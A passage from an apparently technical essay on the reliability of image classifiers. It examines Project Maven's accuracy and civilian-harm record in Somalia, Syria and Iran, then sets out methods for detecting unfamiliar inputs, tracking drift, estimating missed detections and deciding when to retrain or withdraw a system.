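| Afghanistan, then the Philippines, no dates given | 70% success, then 30% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| 2022, Ukraine | 10% to 30%, higher after retraining | The Wire China |
| Tests reported in February 2024 | 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |

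These figures probably measure different things, so they don't form a trend. "More than half of detections wrong" refers to the objects that the software reported, while "identified objects 60% of the time" sounds like the share of real objects that it found. The two measures can give very different results. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven still produced ten false detections per square kilometre long after its introduction in Ukraine. At that rate, searching 1,000 square kilometres would produce 10,000 false detections. If the area contained 100 tanks and Maven found 60 of them, it would have found 60% of the tanks, but only about 0.6% of its detections would be tanks.

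The drop in the Philippines is more informative because the review seems to use one measure for both countries. Manson told The Wire China that the objects had changed and that the background had gone from desert to mostly green. The software may have relied on the yellow ground, or it may never have learned what the new objects looked like. Pasting objects from Afghanistan onto pictures of jungle, with the usual control for editing damage, would distinguish between these explanations. No such test appears in the public accounts.

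In Ukraine, the software failed to recognise objects in snow or tanks with their turrets blown off. The US military collected new satellite pictures, including some of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. The software's recovery after retraining suggests that missing data were a large part of the problem. But a column of tanks on a road is a narrow sample, and a network trained on it might do less well with single tanks hidden among trees.

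Maven has also found things that people missed. In one recording, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the target area, while the software detected the shepherd in less than a second. This is useful, but one recording can't establish an advantage over people. Manson told The Wire China that the team had struggled to compare algorithms with people because it had no baseline for human accuracy.

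The figures are also old. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes great improvements in the wider platform since 2024, but gives no current accuracy for its object recognition. In a March 2026 discussion with Bateman, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson said that target recognition on board drones had not been successful.

### A correct detection and a wrong target

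In November 2026, the monitoring group Airwars published an analysis of what happened after Maven reached Somalia, *Maven's dawn*, by Shabibi (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts for the two years before and after December 2017:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
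| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose 3.2-fold, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by 6 or 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.5 points if the strikes are independent, so chance could explain that part of the increase.

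Shabibi doesn't claim that Maven caused the rise. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia and allowed lower-ranking commanders to approve them. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Kraus adds that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, so the introduction date doesn't show when anyone began to use it. The data undercut any claim that Maven visibly reduced civilian harm there, but they can't show what would have happened without it.

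Even when people know that a mistaken strike used Maven, the classifier may have been right. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said the vehicle was carrying him and two friends home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, Maven correctly identified a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat the people inside as hostile. The image alone may not have shown whether they were.

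The Minab school strike may not have involved a mistake by an image classifier. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

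If a target list still described the building as part of the base, as would have been correct in 2012, a missile that flew exactly to the listed position would have hit a school. Inside Story mentions reports that the US intelligence databases on Iran may have been out of date. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November.

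The Maven Smart System was in use in the war, but image recognition is only one of the many sources it combines. CSIS counts 179 sources for US forces in the Middle East in 2024. To identify the cause at Minab, an investigator would need the date and origin of the target record, the latest image that anyone checked, and the output of any classifier that processed that image. None of these is public. A wrong output on a recent image would be evidence of a classifier error, while an old record that nobody checked would point to the database and the people responsible for it.

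Such evidence may become harder to obtain. The number of strikes that Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria is classified, and CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* omits details of Maven's use because the system is still operational. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has also cut staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a database of records. Investigators inside the military need these records too, even if secrecy about current operations is understandable.

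### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The Air Force program would have been safer if it had flagged the new sensor's pictures as unfamiliar. The simplest way to do this is to reject answers with low confidence, which would have failed in that test. Another is to measure how far a picture's features φ(*x*) are from those of the training data:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(\varphi(x)-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\varphi(x)-\mu)}$$

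Here μ is the average of the training features and Σ describes how they vary together. With a single feature, *d* is the number of standard deviations from the average. When a picture's *d* is above some limit, the system sends the picture to a person or switches to a safer mode.

Such methods work much better on pictures that are very different from the training data than on similar ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared many of them, using networks trained on ImageNet and similar collections. For ImageNet, it measured the chance that a method rates a random unfamiliar picture as less familiar than a random ordinary one. Using the network's confidence alone scored about 0.85 when the unfamiliar pictures were clearly different and 0.76 when they were similar. One of the newer methods raised the first figure to about 0.96 but the second only to 0.78. Such methods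 are therefore likely to detect a broken camera more reliably than an unusual rifle.

Methods that estimate how probable a picture is can also fail. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained networks to make this estimate using small photographs of animals and vehicles. The networks then rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than those photographs.

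False alarms limit these methods too. At the 200-camera site with 720,000 clips a day, a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary clips would send 36,000 to reviewers daily. Accepting all but 1 in 10,000 ordinary clips would reduce this to 72, but many unfamiliar inputs would then get through. The threshold can also reject people it should accept, as when SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected thousands of pictures of the construction worker.

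Shortcuts are harder to catch than missing data because the inputs that expose them may look ordinary, such as a crisp packet in a school. *d* would not flag a tank under cloud if the features came from a network that had learned the sun rule, since such features also hide gaps in coverage. These monitors are a reasonable protection against a new sensor or a covered lens, but they can't replace crossed cases.

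### Tracking drift and finding misses

The conditions around a classifier change even when its values stay fixed. The team can track brightness, image size, scores and alerts for each camera, and compare them with a period when it had tested the system. If a site normally has about 50 false alarms a week, chance alone moves the count by about 7 in either direction, so a week with 80 or 20 needs an explanation. A sudden quiet period may mean someone has moved a camera or its lens is dirty. Manson told The Wire China that even a little sea spray can interrupt tracking on a boat with only one camera.

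A model's accuracy can fall even when its inputs seem unchanged. If an opponent starts moving tanks under cloud instead of in sunshine, a model that uses sunshine to identify tanks will begin to fail, though the share of sunny pictures and the share with tanks may both stay the same. People have to label some of the new pictures to notice this.

Reviewers also have to look at cases the classifier did not flag. Suppose a detector correctly flags 10,000 clips with pedestrians and leaves another million unflagged. Reviewers check 2,000 of the unflagged clips at random and find 4 with a pedestrian. That suggests the detector missed about 2,000 of an estimated 12,000 clips with pedestrians, or about 17%. With only 4 misses found, the true rate could be from about 5% to 34%.

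The team can find more misses by checking a larger share of the clips that scored just below the threshold. If group *k* contains *N*ₖ unflagged clips, and reviewers find *m*ₖ misses among the *n*ₖ they check, the estimated total is

$$\text{misses} = \sum_k N_k \frac{m_k}{n_k}$$

Suppose 10,000 clips scored just below the threshold and 990,000 scored much lower, and reviewers check 1,000 from each group. If they find 150 misses in the first group and 1 in the second, the estimated total is 1,500 + 990 = 2,490 misses. The single low-scoring miss accounts for about 40% of that total, so the team can't skip the second group. Reviews of the crash detectors had the same gap because people checked only the events with the highest scores.

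Random review of footage won't work for guns in schools, because years may pass between guns at any one site. Instead, the team can have staff carry a replica past the cameras at announced times, with the police informed. If the detector finds the replica in all 30 of 30 independent walks, the miss rate for such walks is probably below 10%. The team should also search the footage whenever staff or police find a real weapon without the detector's help. These cases are few, but the detector did not affect which ones were found.

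### Retraining or withdrawing

Retraining makes sense when the investigation points to missing data or a shortcut and the team can supply the right examples. But adding false alarms to the training set can create a new shortcut. If they all come from one school's cameras and the gun pictures don't, the detector can learn that nothing these cameras show is a gun. False alarms at the school would fall, which would look like success, while missed guns would go unnoticed. The team should also film replica guns with the same cameras and add that footage to the training set.

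After retraining a classifier, the team has to repeat the old tests, including the crossed cases and every past failure, because earlier results may no longer hold. A past failure that has been added to the training set is no longer a fresh test, so the team also needs new recordings of the same kind. The team should run the new version alongside the old one before letting the new version trigger any action, and keep the old version in case it has to go back.

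Deciding to withdraw a system is easier if the team sets the limit beforehand. For example, it could suspend the gun detector whenever it finds fewer than 27 of 30 replicas. A detector that finds 95% of replicas would fail this check about 6% of the time, and one that finds 80% would fail it about 88% of the time. A single serious failure can also justify suspension while its cause is unknown, especially if the system acts automatically.

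Withdrawal can be partial. A school can keep the alerts but remove the automatic lockdown, and an army can restrict a classifier to the terrain and sensors on which it has passed its tests. Full withdrawal has fewer drawbacks when something else can do the job. Hempfield could switch off the Wi-Fi sensor because it still had its walk-through detectors. At Kenwood, retraining could have reduced false alarms, but the school also needed a cancellation message that nobody could overlook and a rule that staff check an alert's status before they call the police.
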